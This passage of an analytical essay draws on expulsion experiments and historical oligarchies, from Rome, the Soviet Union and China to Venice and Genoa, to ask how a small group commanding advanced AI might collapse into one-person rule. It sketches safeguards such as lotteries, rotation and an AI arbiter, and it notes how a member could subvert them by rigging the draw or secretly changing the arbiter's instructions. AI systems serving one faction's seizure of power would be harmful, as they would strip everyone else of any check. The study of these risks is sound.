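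Four of the 33 lost their places after the final round, when removing them could no longer benefit anyone. The players who voted against them probably wanted to punish them.

This is good evidence that a power to expel can strengthen a group, but the expulsions were very different from the purges in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where the survivors divide a fixed amount of wealth among fewer people. In the Brown experiment, expelled members had still been contributing about 6 dollars a round on average, so losing one cost each remaining member about 1.20 dollars a round, and nobody could make money by expelling a generous contributor.

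A group controlling advanced AI might be closer to the case with fixed wealth. If machines did almost all the work, the group would lose little by expelling a member and could still divide her share.

### Victims who have broken no rule

Experiments can also remove rule-breaking as a reason for turning on someone. In the game in *How to choose your victim* (Abbink and Doğan, 2019), each member of a group of four could name one of the others or nobody. If three members all named the fourth, he lost his payoff and they gained. Any one of the three could save him by not naming him.

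The study had 860 participants in Amsterdam and Cologne. When groups played repeatedly, they often agreed on a victim even for modest gains, and they were more likely to do so when the gains were larger. Requiring everyone except the target to agree often failed to protect the target, even though this is about as strict as an expulsion rule can be without giving the target a veto.

Abbink and Doğan found no evidence that people joined in against another member because they feared becoming the victim. This suggests that fear isn't necessary for a group to turn on a member, but it doesn't show that fear would be unimportant in a ruling group, where a victim could lose her freedom or her life.

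*Repayment and exclusion in a microfinance experiment* studies expulsion that can involve both punishment and gain. Members of a borrowing group who help to repay a loan can vote to expel others, and those who remain then take part in a shared activity. The underlying theory predicts that expulsion is most likely when the loan is large and some members gain much more than others from the shared activity, and the results were consistent with this.

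### Harsher judgement of members

Groups sometimes judge a member who behaves badly more harshly than an outsider who does the same. Psychologists call this the *black sheep effect*. José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens reported it in 1988, in experiments with Belgian students. The students rated unlikeable Belgian students lower than unlikeable North African students, but they rated likeable Belgians higher than likeable North Africans. The researchers proposed that groups judge bad members more harshly because those members threaten the group's good opinion of itself.

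The effect could make a purge easier once colleagues saw someone as disloyal. But it offers little support for the claim that excluding outsiders leads a group to exclude its own members. The students rated people rather than expelling them, and membership raised the ratings of those who met the group's standards. None of the experiments described here ran a better test, which would have some groups exclude outsiders first and then compare how readily they and other groups expelled their own members.

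### Stakes, strangers and enforcement

The sums in these experiments were small, and raising them had mixed effects. In some of Jandoc and Juarez's sessions, the pot for the last game rose to $50. All three players survived in 62 per cent of those games, compared with 40 per cent of last games with a pot of $5 or $20. The difference was not significant when they compared whole sessions, but the effect was significant in a regression using individual games. In Abbink and Doğan's game, larger gains led people to choose victims more often.

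One possible reason is that the weakest player in Jandoc and Juarez's experiment could refuse a dangerous pact, and a larger pot gave her more reason to be careful, whereas the victim in Abbink and Doğan's game had no say, and larger gains gave the others more reason to attack him. For insiders in an AI-backed group, both the gain from a purge and the danger of being purged next would be very large, and the experiments can't show which would matter more.

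Most participants were also anonymous strangers who would part within a couple of hours. Jandoc and Juarez reshuffled their groups after each game, so a player who betrayed a partner would seldom suffer for it later. Insiders who expected to rule together for decades would have more reason to protect their reputations, at least among colleagues who would still be there to punish them.

In the expulsion games, software carried out every decision immediately, and the loser couldn't resist. This makes the games a poor model of rulers who depend on soldiers, but they could be a much better model of a group whose AI systems obeyed every majority vote, because its members could remove a colleague almost as easily as the Brown students did by ticking a box on a screen.

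## Collective leaderships that ended in one-person rule, and some that did not

Tullock wrote that, empirically, "the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man," a line quoted in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2008). He attributed this to ambition, which leads one member to try to gain the upper hand. If he succeeds, he rules alone. If he fails, his colleagues remove him and the group continues until another member tries. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that most non-democracies in practice have several rulers, but they don't give a count.

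A group might also become dangerous simply because it has shrunk, as the trio of Ana, Ben and Carl does when it loses a member, and the shrinking then causes the purge. Alternatively, an ambitious member may cause both the shrinking and the purge, in which case the group's small size is only a sign of what he is doing. A group could guard against the first danger by promptly replacing anyone who died or left, but that would do little against a member who already had more power than the others.

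### Two Roman triumvirates

In 60 BC Pompey, Crassus and Julius Caesar made a private pact to dominate Roman politics. Within five years each had command of an army. Crassus died in 53 BC fighting the Parthians, so the group shrank to two without anyone plotting against him. Less than four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war. Pompey lost and fled to Egypt, where the king's men killed him. Caesar then ruled alone until a group of senators killed him in 44 BC.

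Neither Caesar nor Pompey caused Crassus's death, so the civil war that followed is fairly good evidence that shrinking from three partners to two can be dangerous in itself. Some ancient writers blamed the war on his death. But Caesar's daughter Julia, who was married to Pompey, had also died the year before Crassus. The immediate dispute was over whether Caesar had to give up his army before he could become consul again. His enemies might have prosecuted him once he was a private citizen, although historians disagree about how serious that danger was. If Caesar believed the danger was real, fear of being out of power helped start the war.

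Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus formed a second triumvirate in 43 BC. This one had legal powers, and each member again had an army. They began by publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. In 36 BC Lepidus tried to take Sicily for himself, and Octavian persuaded his soldiers to desert. Lepidus lost his share of power but remained Rome's chief priest until he died more than twenty years later. Octavian defeated Antony in 31 BC, and Antony killed himself the following year.

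If Antony had been looking ahead, he should have protected Lepidus, since Antony himself was likely to be removed next. But he was busy in the east, and Octavian didn't need his help to remove Lepidus. Ambition explains this case better than narrowing does, because Octavian gained Lepidus's troops and became much stronger.

### The French Consulate

In 1799 five Directors governed France. Two of them, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès and Roger Ducos, planned a coup against the other three and needed a general to carry it out. They chose Napoleon Bonaparte, who took command of the troops in Paris. After the coup in November, the three men became provisional consuls.

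Sieyès had hoped to write a constitution that limited Bonaparte's role. About five weeks after the coup of November 1799, France had a constitution that made Bonaparte First Consul for ten years. The second and third consuls could write their opinions in a register, after which Bonaparte's decision was enough. Sieyès and Ducos moved to the Senate, and Sieyès received a country estate. Bonaparte became consul for life in 1802 and emperor in 1804.

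The shrinking of the group explains little about Bonaparte's dominance, because he commanded the soldiers and was dominant from the first day. Sieyès allied himself with a stronger partner, which is roughly the mistake the weakest players made in Jandoc and Juarez's experiment. The two consuls who replaced Sieyès and Ducos never threatened Bonaparte and held high office under him for years, so an insider without power can be quite safe.

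### The Soviet leadership after Lenin

The Politburo, the small committee that led the Soviet Communist Party, had seven full members in April 1922. Archontology, a reference site on holders of political office, lists them as Lenin, Trotsky, Zinoviev, Kamenev, Rykov, Tomsky and Stalin. By the end of 1940, only Stalin was still alive. Lenin had died in 1924, Tomsky had shot himself, the state had executed Zinoviev, Kamenev and Rykov, and a Soviet agent had killed Trotsky in Mexico.

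Lenin's illness and death upset the balance. Trotsky looked like the greatest danger because he headed the army, and Zinoviev, Kamenev and Stalin united against him. Lenin had left a letter asking the party to remove Stalin as general secretary, a post that gave Stalin great influence over party appointments. According to the historian Pierre Broué, when senior party members heard the letter in May 1924, Zinoviev defended Stalin by assuring them that Lenin's fears about him had proved unfounded, and he and Kamenev proposed that Stalin keep the job.

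Trotsky left the war commissariat in January 1925 and then, as Tony Cliff recounts in *Trotsky*, stopped criticising official policy even inside the Politburo. By the end of that year his three opponents had split. The modern introduction to Zinoviev's *Speeches to the 14th Party Congress* (1926) attributes the split to disputes over the peasantry and over whether socialism could be built in one country. So policy disagreements may have mattered as well as ambition.

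At the congress in December 1925, Kamenev warned against personal rule in a speech published as *Kamenev on Stalin*. Stalin (1925) replied by mocking the opposition's leaders for agreeing only on reforming the Secretariat, the office he ran. The Secretariat was the source of his power, but they had recognized this too late. Stalin also presented himself as the protector of his colleagues. He said he had resisted demands for harsher measures against Trotsky because a party that cut off "one limb, tomorrow another, the day after tomorrow a third" would have nothing left. He added that the party could only be led collectively.

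Stalin was describing the fear of being next, and he used it to win over people he would later destroy. Nikolai Bukharin, by then a Politburo member, heckled the opposition from the floor. The following summer, in *The Party and the Opposition Block* (1926), he told Leningrad officials how the leadership had beaten a new alliance of Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev. Stalin forced Bukharin out of the Politburo in 1929, and Tomsky and Rykov in 1930.

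In the expulsion model, the weaker partners should have refused to take part in the removals. They probably misjudged who was strongest. Everyone could see Trotsky's army, but the combined effect of thousands of party appointments was harder to judge. Each removal also made the next one easier, so ambition and the shrinking of the leadership both contributed to one-person rule in these years.

### The purges of the 1930s

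Stalin had no serious rival by 1936, so the narrowing of the ruling group can't explain the killings of 1936 to 1938. In the 2008 version of their expulsion model, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin reported that only 12 of the 40 people appointed to the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, including non-voting members, survived through 1952. They also noted that some of those later executed had voted to execute Bukharin and Rykov.

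According to *State Security Chief*, a chapter in a biography of the secret police chief Nikolai Yezhov, he demanded death for Bukharin and Rykov at the Central Committee meeting of February and March 1937. Some participants thought this too severe a punishment for their colleagues. At Stalin's suggestion, the committee referred the case to Yezhov's police, who arrested the two men on the spot. The state shot Bukharin and Rykov in 1938 and Yezhov in 1940.

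Several of Yezhov's colleagues were also purged. His predecessor, Genrikh Yagoda, sent Stalin testimony against Bukharin and Rykov in September 1936, shortly before losing his job. The police arrested Yagoda the next March. Lev Mironov, one of his interrogators, was himself under arrest by June. Yakov Agranov, Yezhov's first deputy, praised him in a speech at the 1937 meeting and was dead by August 1938.

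Ordinary members of the Central Committee also took part in removing their colleagues. In May 1937, Stalin sent them a ballot, *Expel Rudzutak and Tukhachevsky*, to expel two members and transfer their cases to the police. Of the 139 members elected in 1934, only 32 survived to March 1939, and the state executed 94 of the rest, according to *The Soviet Elite, 1917–1991*, a site based on figures by the historians Mawdsley and White.

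These figures are consistent with the claim that people who vote to exclude others become victims themselves, but they don't establish it. Vyacheslav Molotov and Kliment Voroshilov also backed the purges, and both died in old age. A yes vote clearly did little to keep anyone safe, but because almost everybody voted yes, it can't explain who was killed and who wasn't.

### The Soviet leadership after Stalin

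In 1952 Stalin enlarged the top committee, which was renamed the Presidium, to 25 members. On the day he died in March 1953, his closest colleagues cut it to ten. One of the ten, Lavrentiy Beria, controlled the secret police and its troops, which frightened the others. Because Beria's men guarded the Kremlin, the others secretly brought in army officers to arrest him. The officers did so at a Presidium meeting in June, and he was dead by the end of the year.

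Georgy Malenkov, Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich had all supported Beria's arrest. In 1957 they assembled a Presidium majority to remove Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader. Khrushchev insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do this, and the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, provided aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov as well.

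Once again, people who had helped with one removal became victims of the next, but the penalty for losing was now much lighter. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and both he and Kaganovich lived into their nineties. The survivors of Stalin's rule knew how dangerous it was to let a winner kill the losers, so narrowing the group after his death didn't restart the killing, although several dismissals followed. This resembles the peaceful pattern in Egorov and Sonin's model of rulers and challengers.

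Khrushchev's colleagues forced him to retire on a pension in October 1964. The Central Committee then decided that nobody should lead both the party and the government, so Leonid Brezhnev led the party and Alexei Kosygin the government. Brezhnev gradually became dominant, and two men who had helped to remove Khrushchev lost their positions. Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, lost influence from 1965 and his Politburo seat in 1975. Nikolai Podgorny lost his post as head of state in 1977, and Brezhnev took it.

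Even so, the group lasted for 18 years without killing any of its members. Dividing the top jobs probably helped, as did Brezhnev's habit of leaving officials in their posts, which gave them less reason to plot than Khrushchev's constant reorganisations had. It's hard to say how much of this stability was due to these arrangements and how much to Brezhnev himself, who was cautious and, in his last years, ill.

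### China under Xi Jinping

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Chinese leaders adopted rules and customs to prevent another ruler like him. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms. Senior leaders later divided policy areas among themselves and began retiring at a customary age.

In November 2012, Xi Jinping became head of the party and of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. His anti-corruption campaign brought down senior politicians and generals, including two former vice-chairmen of the commission. In 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader.

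The commission then consisted of Xi and six officers. The party has since expelled five of the six: Li Shangfu in 2024, Miao Hua and He Weidong in 2025, and Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in September 2026. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, helps oversee discipline in the armed forces, and the party promoted him to the Politburo on 29 October 2026. He is the commission's only member apart from Xi, as ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo* (2026). Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, likewise counted two filled seats out of seven on 4 November.

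Xi was already dominant when the party chose this commission, so his dominance did not result from the commission's shrinking. It is harder to tell whether he removed the officers to gain even more control, because they were corrupt, or because he suspected them of disloyalty. The party's explanation is that it must cleanse itself to survive. The October meeting's communique, published in People's Daily as *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), calls "self-reform" one of two ways to escape the cycle of rise and fall. By this reasoning, purges make the regime safer, regardless of how they affect its members.

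Zhang Youxia was on the Politburo when it approved Li's expulsion in 2024, but the party doesn't publish how members vote. The Politburo later approved the commission's report on Zhang's own case, according to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). By then the commission had only two active members.

The timing of two purges fits poorly with the model of Melnick and colleagues, in which supporters become safer the longer they last. *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Zhang as a close ally of Xi, yet he came under investigation in the fourteenth year of Xi's rule. Stalin's worst purge also began about 14 years after he became general secretary. Two rulers can't disprove a model of averages, but these cases suggest that long service doesn't reliably protect an insider.

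The Straits Times also reports that the removals have left key posts vacant and raised doubts about China's readiness for war. A ruler with AI commanders could avoid both problems.

### Juntas that rotated or held together

Many of these cases are famous because they ended dramatically, which makes them a poor sample. The political scientists Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may overlook less dramatic ways in which leaders manage their colleagues, and say that elite politics in autocracies is often "quite mundane and non-violent". Outcomes were more mixed in three South American military regimes.

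Five generals served in turn as president of Brazil between 1964 and 1985, each for a limited term. When a stroke disabled the second of them in 1969, the three service ministers governed for two months, and senior officers then chose a successor. In 1977 President Ernesto Geisel dismissed the army minister, Sylvio Frota, who wanted to be the next president, and Frota failed to rally the other generals. A 1965 law limited how long an officer could remain a general, which made it harder to build a personal following.

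In Argentina, the commanders of the army, navy and air force took power in 1976 and divided government posts among the three services. General Videla was president for five years. His successor, General Viola, lasted about eight months before the junta replaced him. The junta survived until Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, and civilians took over the following year. In 1985 a court convicted five of its nine former members.

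Chile came closer to personal rule. Augusto Pinochet first said that the presidency would rotate among the four commanders who took power in 1973, but he kept it. In 1978 he and the other two removed the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, who had opposed him. The junta still had to agree unanimously on new laws. When Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 and sought emergency powers, the other commanders refused.

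Ambitious men served in all three regimes, so ambition alone doesn't produce one-person rule. Each president depended on an officer corps that predated him and expected to outlast him. Pinochet, who led the largest force and stayed in command of it, went furthest toward one-person rule.

### Narrowing or ambition

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Who held force | What first upset the balance | Who lost power, in order | Had they backed earlier removals? |
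|---|---|---|---|---|
| First triumvirate | Each member | Crassus's death | Pompey | There were none |
| Second triumvirate | Each member | Lepidus's bid for Sicily | Lepidus, Antony | No |
| French Consulate | Bonaparte | The coup itself | Sieyès and Ducos | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1922–30 | Trotsky until 1925, later Stalin's allies | Lenin's illness and death | Trotsky; Zinoviev and Kamenev; Bukharin, Tomsky and Rykov | Mostly |
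| Soviet Union, 1953–57 | Beria (police), Zhukov and others (army) | Stalin's death | Beria; Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich; Zhukov | Mostly |
| Soviet Union, 1964–82 | No single member | Brezhnev's slow rise | Shelepin, Podgorny | Yes |
| China since 2022 | Xi | Xi was already dominant | Li; Miao and He; Zhang Youxia and Liu | Votes are secret |
| Brazil | The officer corps | The president's stroke in 1969 | Frota | Unclear |
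| Argentina | Three commanders | Viola's removal | Viola | There were none |
| Chile | Four commanders | Pinochet's hold on the presidency | Leigh | There were none |

A death or illness upset the balance in four of the ten cases, and in three of those someone lost power within a few years. The narrowing of the group therefore seems to affect when a struggle begins. The winner was usually someone who already controlled soldiers or appointments. In revolutionary France and present-day China, that control came before the group narrowed, so ambition, or at least one man's dominance, more likely caused both the narrowing and the one-person rule.

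### If AI did the enforcing

Control of force would matter even more in a group that controlled advanced AI. Lepidus fell because his soldiers deserted, and Beria fell because his colleagues could find armed men outside his control to arrest him. Machines that obeyed only one member wouldn't desert, and if he controlled all of them, his colleagues would have nobody to send against him. A group whose members each commanded separate machines would be more like the first triumvirate, with the same risk of war between the last two members.

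Stalin needed years to fill the party with people who owed their jobs to him. A group that governed through AI might have only a dozen posts that mattered as much, those with permission to change the systems' instructions. Having so few posts would make personal rule quicker to establish, but it might also make it easier to prevent, since a group of nine can keep track of a dozen appointments.

Members would still fear being removed next, whether humans or AI did the enforcing. After 1953 that fear made Soviet leaders gentler with one another, because each knew he might lose the next struggle. Someone with sole control of the AI would not have that fear. The South American presidents answered to an officer corps, and a group that had replaced its officers with AI would have to create another body that could make a leader step down.

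## Institutions that kept oligarchies stable for long periods

For more than six centuries, the nobles of Venice had a body that could restrain and even remove their leader. From 1297 they also shut nearly everyone else out of politics. They did not then purge one another, and their republic survived until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797. Their record is the strongest evidence against the claim that narrow ruling groups are fragile.

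### Limits on the doge

Venice's head of state, the doge, held office for life. Between 810 and 1032 most doges came from three families. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, trace the doge's loss of power to the growth of long-distance trade, which made many merchants rich enough to demand a say in government. From 1032 doges could no longer appoint their successors. In 1172 a crowd killed Doge Vitale Michiel II after his fleet returned in disarray from an expedition against Constantinople, and the leading merchants then set up an assembly called the Great Council.

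Each new doge of Venice swore an oath that listed what he could not do, such as take state property or preside over cases against himself. The Great Council added to the list at every election, when there was no doge in office to object. According to *The Doge*, by History Walks Venice, the document grew from about a dozen pages to more than three hundred. A council of six also had to approve the doge's important decisions.

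### The closing of the Great Council

Before 1297, seats on Venice's Great Council changed hands often. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, and 50 new families had taken 13 per cent of the seats. Most of the newcomers had made money in long-distance trade, and even some of the most powerful old families were losing ground to them.

Puga and Trefler argue that trade made Venice's richest families strong enough to close the Great Council to newcomers, but also produced rivals who might displace them. After four failed motions, these families won a vote in February 1297 to restrict membership. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years could keep his seat if 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council, which older families controlled, approved. Most other candidates faced much greater obstacles. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather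 had sat.

The families behind the closing of Venice's Great Council won over people who might have led a revolt against it by giving them seats. The Council grew from about 415 members to about 950, and of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none in the years just before the closing.

Even so, the years from 1300 to 1355 were the most violent in the republic's history. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates forced their way into the Council chamber while armed supporters waited outside. Someone had overheard the plot, and the authorities executed all 12 that night. In 1310 nobles led an armed rising, which failed after a defector revealed it and a storm stopped the two groups of rebels from coordinating. Historians disagree about whether the leaders opposed the closing or had personal and family grudges. An observer in 1310 might reasonably have called the regime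 fragile.

Members' seats were much safer once the new system had settled. Puga and Trefler estimate that families left the Council at a rate of 1.2 per cent a year before the closing, but only 0.14 per cent a year after 1323. This is good evidence against the claim that groups that exclude outsiders tend to start excluding their own members. Because membership depended on ancestry, a leader could not easily pack the Council with supporters or remove his rivals from it.

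### Choosing a doge by lot and vote

From 1268 until 1797, Venice's Great Council chose each doge in ten steps. Molinari (2019) lists the steps in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*.

| Step | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 men | Lot, from Council members aged 30 or over |
| 2 | 9 | Lot, from the 30 |
| 3 | 40 | Vote, each needing 7 of the 9 |
| 4 | 12 | Lot, from the 40 |
| 5 | 25 | Vote, each needing 9 of the 12 |
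| 6 | 9 | Lot, from the 25 |
| 7 | 45 | Vote, each needing 7 of the 9 |
| 8 | 11 | Lot, from the 45 |
| 9 | 41 | Vote, each needing 9 of the 11 |
| 10 | The doge | Vote, needing 25 of the 41 |

No family could have two members on the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. Campaigning was a crime, and the electors stayed in a wing of the palace with boarded windows until they finished. The first nine steps took about three days on average.

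Drawing lots meant that nobody knew in advance which electors to bribe, and it made a majority's victory uncertain. In a simple vote between two factions, a faction with 60 per cent of the electors always wins. By the formula in *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007), it would win only about 67 per cent of the time under the Venetian procedure, and a faction with 75 per cent would win about 88 per cent. A minority with 29 per cent of the electors had a better than even chance of reaching a stage at which the majority had to bargain with it.

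The procedure also gave candidates' supporters a reason to want a broad following, unlike the winners in the expulsion model, who want few partners. Mowbray and Gollmann assume that a new doge shares a fixed reward among his supporters. In a simple vote, a supporter's expected gain is highest in a faction with just over half the electors, since extra members only reduce each share. Under the Venetian rules, it was highest in a faction with about three-quarters of them, because extra members also improved the chance of winning.

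These calculations assume that electors never change sides, and they ignore the rule about families. The assumption of two factions is fairly realistic, though. Molinari notes that the nobles were divided into old and new houses that often fought over the dogeship. She concludes that drawing lots and requiring large majorities could have stopped any one house from seizing power permanently.

Doges elected under this procedure also tended to serve for less time. Half of the 75 served for six years or less, compared with a median of 11 years for earlier doges. Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon (2020) explain in *Long live the doge?* how electors could limit a lifetime appointment by choosing a man with few years left to live, and the doge could not repeal that limit.

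### The Council of Ten

Within a month of the 1310 rising, Venice created a small security committee, the Council of Ten, to track down the rebels' supporters. It became permanent, and in 1319 it set up its own police force. Puga and Trefler write that as few as 20 families controlled the Council of Ten in the fourteenth century and that it did not answer to the Great Council.

Venice's Council of Ten used its powers against insiders. In 1355 Doge Marino Falier plotted to overthrow the Great Council, and the Ten had him beheaded. In 1457 they forced Doge Francesco Foscari to resign after 34 years in office. Other nobles had reason to fear both men, and neither case set off a wider purge.

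Short terms on the Council of Ten may be one reason Venice's oligarchy remained stable. Once its rules had settled, the Great Council elected the Ten for a single year, and members could not serve two terms in a row or sit with a relative. A man who abused his position would soon be an ordinary noble whom his successors could investigate. The Great Council could also curb the Ten, as it did in 1582 by refusing to elect the extra members who sat with them.

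### What the closing cost

After 1323 the nobles began to restrict access to trade. The most valuable goods travelled in galley convoys, and Venice began to auction the use of state-owned galleys to nobles alone. Puga and Trefler examined surviving contracts for the partnerships that had once let poor merchants trade with rich men's money. Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the contracts from 1241 to 1261 and 27 per cent of those from 1310 to 1323, but in only one contract after 1324. Few documents survive for the later years, but the contracts of one notary who worked before and after 1324 show a similar fall, from 16 to 3 per cent.

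The trade then became concentrated among fewer nobles. After 1380, two-thirds of noble families took part in it. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families held 38 per cent of all the galley shares. The richest families pooled their money through marriage, and almost none of those admitted during the closing gained much from the trade. By the late fourteenth century many nobles, perhaps most, were poor.

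Venetian nobles did exclude some of their own, but those excluded lost income rather than their seats on the Great Council. In 1367 poor nobles used their votes to pass a law, on the fifth attempt and against the richest families, that required the Great Council to approve every candidate for a government job. Between 1380 and 1420 further laws reserved particular posts for poor nobles. The rich had reason to tolerate these laws because poor nobles might otherwise have organised a revolt.

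Puga and Trefler also link the closing of Venice's Great Council to the city's long withdrawal from maritime trade. The wider economic damage is harder to estimate because plague and wars with Genoa also hurt the economy, and by the mid-1500s industry had become the main source of growth.

### Equality among Greek oligarchs

Many Greek cities in the fifth and fourth centuries BC were oligarchies, in which a minority of citizens held political power. In *Classical Greek Oligarchy*, Simonton (2017) argues that oligarchy arose alongside democracy and in reaction to it. Oligarchs had to keep cooperating with one another while stopping ordinary citizens from organising. They repressed selected opponents, rewarded informers and tried to control public spaces where a crowd might form.

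According to a review of the book in VoegelinView, cooperation was difficult because each oligarch thought his qualities made him indispensable, and an insult to his honour could lead to violence. The oligarchs therefore tried to keep one another roughly equal. They voted by secret ballot, which let a man oppose a powerful colleague without making an enemy of him. They limited displays of wealth, which could humiliate poorer colleagues or attract a personal following. They also held drinking parties to build agreement, and could censure or exile a member who caused trouble.

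Some Greek oligarchies, including those at Corinth and Thebes, lasted for many years, as Anderson (2018) notes in a review of Simonton's book. But Simonton acknowledges that there is very little evidence about how oligarchs governed, so it is hard to tell which institutions contributed most to stability.

Many Greek oligarchies still fell. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a united oligarchy is hard to destroy from within, but that oligarchs often quarrelled and one side might then appeal to the common people. Other oligarchies let too few men hold office. At Heraclea, the excluded men agitated until the ruling group grew to six hundred. Foreign powers also affected whether oligarchies survived, because Athens often supported democrats in other cities and Sparta often supported oligarchs.

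The 30 men who took control of Athens in 404 BC, after Sparta had defeated the city, formed one of the smallest and shortest-lived of the famous oligarchies. According to the historian Xenophon, they listed 3,000 citizens whom they could not execute without a vote of the city's council, and they claimed the power to kill anyone else. When Theramenes, one of the Thirty, objected to the killings, the council seemed likely to side with him. Critias, another member of the Thirty, brought in armed men, struck Theramenes off the list and had him put to death. The Thirty lost power within a year.

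The claim that exclusion turns inward, from outsiders to members, predicts this outcome, and the contrast with Venice helps to show when the claim holds. Both regimes distinguished sharply between insiders and outsiders. In Athens, one man with armed supporters could make a colleague an outsider in an afternoon. Venice defined insiders by ancestry, and hundreds of nobles had an interest in keeping that rule.

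### Genoa's hired magistrate

In twelfth-century Genoa, two rival clans each had soldiers and fortified towers. Greif argues in *Building a State* that fear of each other kept them at peace from 1099 to 1154, but also led them to seek fewer trading rights abroad than they could profitably have won. New rights would have made the city richer and therefore more tempting to seize, so each clan would have had to spend more on defence.

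After civil wars in 1164–69 and 1189–94, Genoa began bringing in a *podestà*, a man from another city who served as military leader, judge and administrator, usually for one year. He came with his own soldiers but was weaker than either of the city's two rival clans.

The podestà's weakness helped keep the peace. Suppose each clan has a strength of 5 and the podestà has 2. He is too weak to make himself dictator, but if one clan attacks, he and the other clan have a combined strength of 7 and can defeat it. The attacker could offer him a bribe to change sides, but after winning it would have 5 to his 2 and no reason to pay. This commitment problem, often a source of instability, gives him a reason to stay loyal and earn his salary.

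Genoa's rules also made other kinds of bargain difficult. The podestà and his close relatives could not buy property, and they could not marry, do business with or socialise with the Genoese. At the end of his term he had to stay for 15 days while auditors examined his conduct, and then leave.

Genoa's podestà system lasted almost 150 years. By 1314 the city's trade was more than 46 times what it had been in 1160. But the system gave the clans no reason to disarm, and it worked only while they were fairly equal in strength. In the example, if one clan grows to 8, the podestà and the other clan can no longer stop it. After 1339 the balance broke down, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the next two centuries.

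### One term in Mexico

The party that became Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in 1946 held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. It gave each president enormous power but made him leave office when his term ended. In 1928, supporters of former president Álvaro Obregón had already changed the constitution to allow him a second term. He won the election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, founded the party the next year, partly to stop revolutionary generals from fighting over the succession.

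At first Calles kept directing the government from behind the scenes, until President Lázaro Cárdenas exiled him in 1936. From Cárdenas onwards, each president served a single six-year term, in effect chose the party's next candidate, and left office.

An ambitious politician who lost the contest could wait six years for another chance, which was safer than rebelling. Ambitious politicians also helped enforce the term limit, since a president who stayed on would have blocked everyone waiting for the job.

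### Large groups and outside enemies

The long-lived oligarchies were much larger than a committee. Venice's Great Council eventually had more than two thousand members, and Mexico's ruling party included whole unions and peasant organisations. A large membership makes a purge harder to organise, because plotters need hundreds of votes and any recruit may inform on them.

Smith and Al-Bawwab point out in *Constraining Elites* that in a group as large as Venice's nobility, each member has little reason to keep watch on the leaders. A small clique would normally be expected to take over, yet they find that none did until the late Renaissance. This finding is in some tension with the estimate that 20 families controlled the Council of Ten two centuries earlier, although those families could have controlled the committee without controlling the state.

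Venice had small bodies with great power, but the larger Great Council backed them and regularly replaced their members. Its history is therefore weak evidence that ten people without such a council would be stable. The Thirty at Athens were closer to that size, and they turned on each other within months.

An outside enemy may also have held some of these groups together. Genoa's two main clans began to cooperate in 1154, when the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with an army. They won trading rights around the Mediterranean, but civil war broke out in 1164, the year the threat receded. Greif argues that the threat had made the city less worth seizing, so the clans had much more to gain from fighting over it once the threat was gone.

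Outside enemies can't fully explain Venice's stability, because Venice and Genoa faced many of the same dangers, including each other, but only Genoa had repeated civil wars. Genoa in 1164 is still an uncomfortable precedent for a group with decisive AI power, which would have an enormous prize to divide and, by definition, no outsider who could take it away.

### Devices for ten people commanding AI

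| Device | What it relied on in the past | How it might work for about ten people |
|---|---|---|
| No member controls force alone | Clans, officers or councils that could resist a leader | Well, if the machines won't obey any one member |
| Rotation in office | Rivals who gained when the leader left | Well, if one term is too short to gain lasting control |
| Choice by lot | A large pool and infrequent draws | Poorly for routine decisions |
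| Mutual surveillance | Watchers who soon left office | Well, if every member sees the same records |
| Fixed rules of entry | Many members with an interest in keeping them | Poorly, if a majority can change the list |

Drawing lots is much less useful in a small group. The Venetian procedure can't run with fewer than 45 electors, but a group could use a simpler version. Suppose that in the fictional council of nine, any change to the AI systems' instructions needs the consent of all three members of a panel drawn by lot. If six members plotted together, they would fill all three seats in about 24 per cent of draws. If they could keep asking for new draws, they would probably succeed by the third. The lottery would protect the other three members only if draws were rare or a failed attempt exposed the plot. Members would also have to trust the draw. In Venice a boy drew the balls in front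 of the Council, but if software made the draw, a member who controlled it could fix the result.

AI would improve surveillance more than the other devices that kept oligarchies stable. Venetian nobles relied on informers and luck to discover plots, whereas AI systems could record every order and every change of access. But if only the group's chair could read the records, he could use them to purge his colleagues. Venice addressed this problem by changing the watchers every year, which is difficult in a group of ten because the same few people would soon return to the role.

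A group might also try to build its own podestà, an AI system with a modest share of the machines and instructions to defend any member under attack. It could serve for longer than a year without forming the personal and family ties that a human podestà might. Like a human podestà, it would have to be too weak to rule but strong enough to decide a conflict between members, so the group would have to adjust its strength whenever the members' own systems improved. A member who secretly changed its instructions would gain its support while the others still relied on it for defense.

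Fixed membership would be the hardest of these institutions for a small group controlling AI to copy. Venice's nobles could refuse almost all newcomers because their sons replaced them, and one death hardly affected a council of a thousand. In a group of ten that admitted nobody new, every death would change the balance among the survivors.

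## Succession in narrow regimes and under permanent AI-backed rule

In a narrow regime, the ruler's death usually matters most, because the other insiders' positions depend on who comes next. A ruler can name an heir or refuse to name one, and both choices are dangerous.

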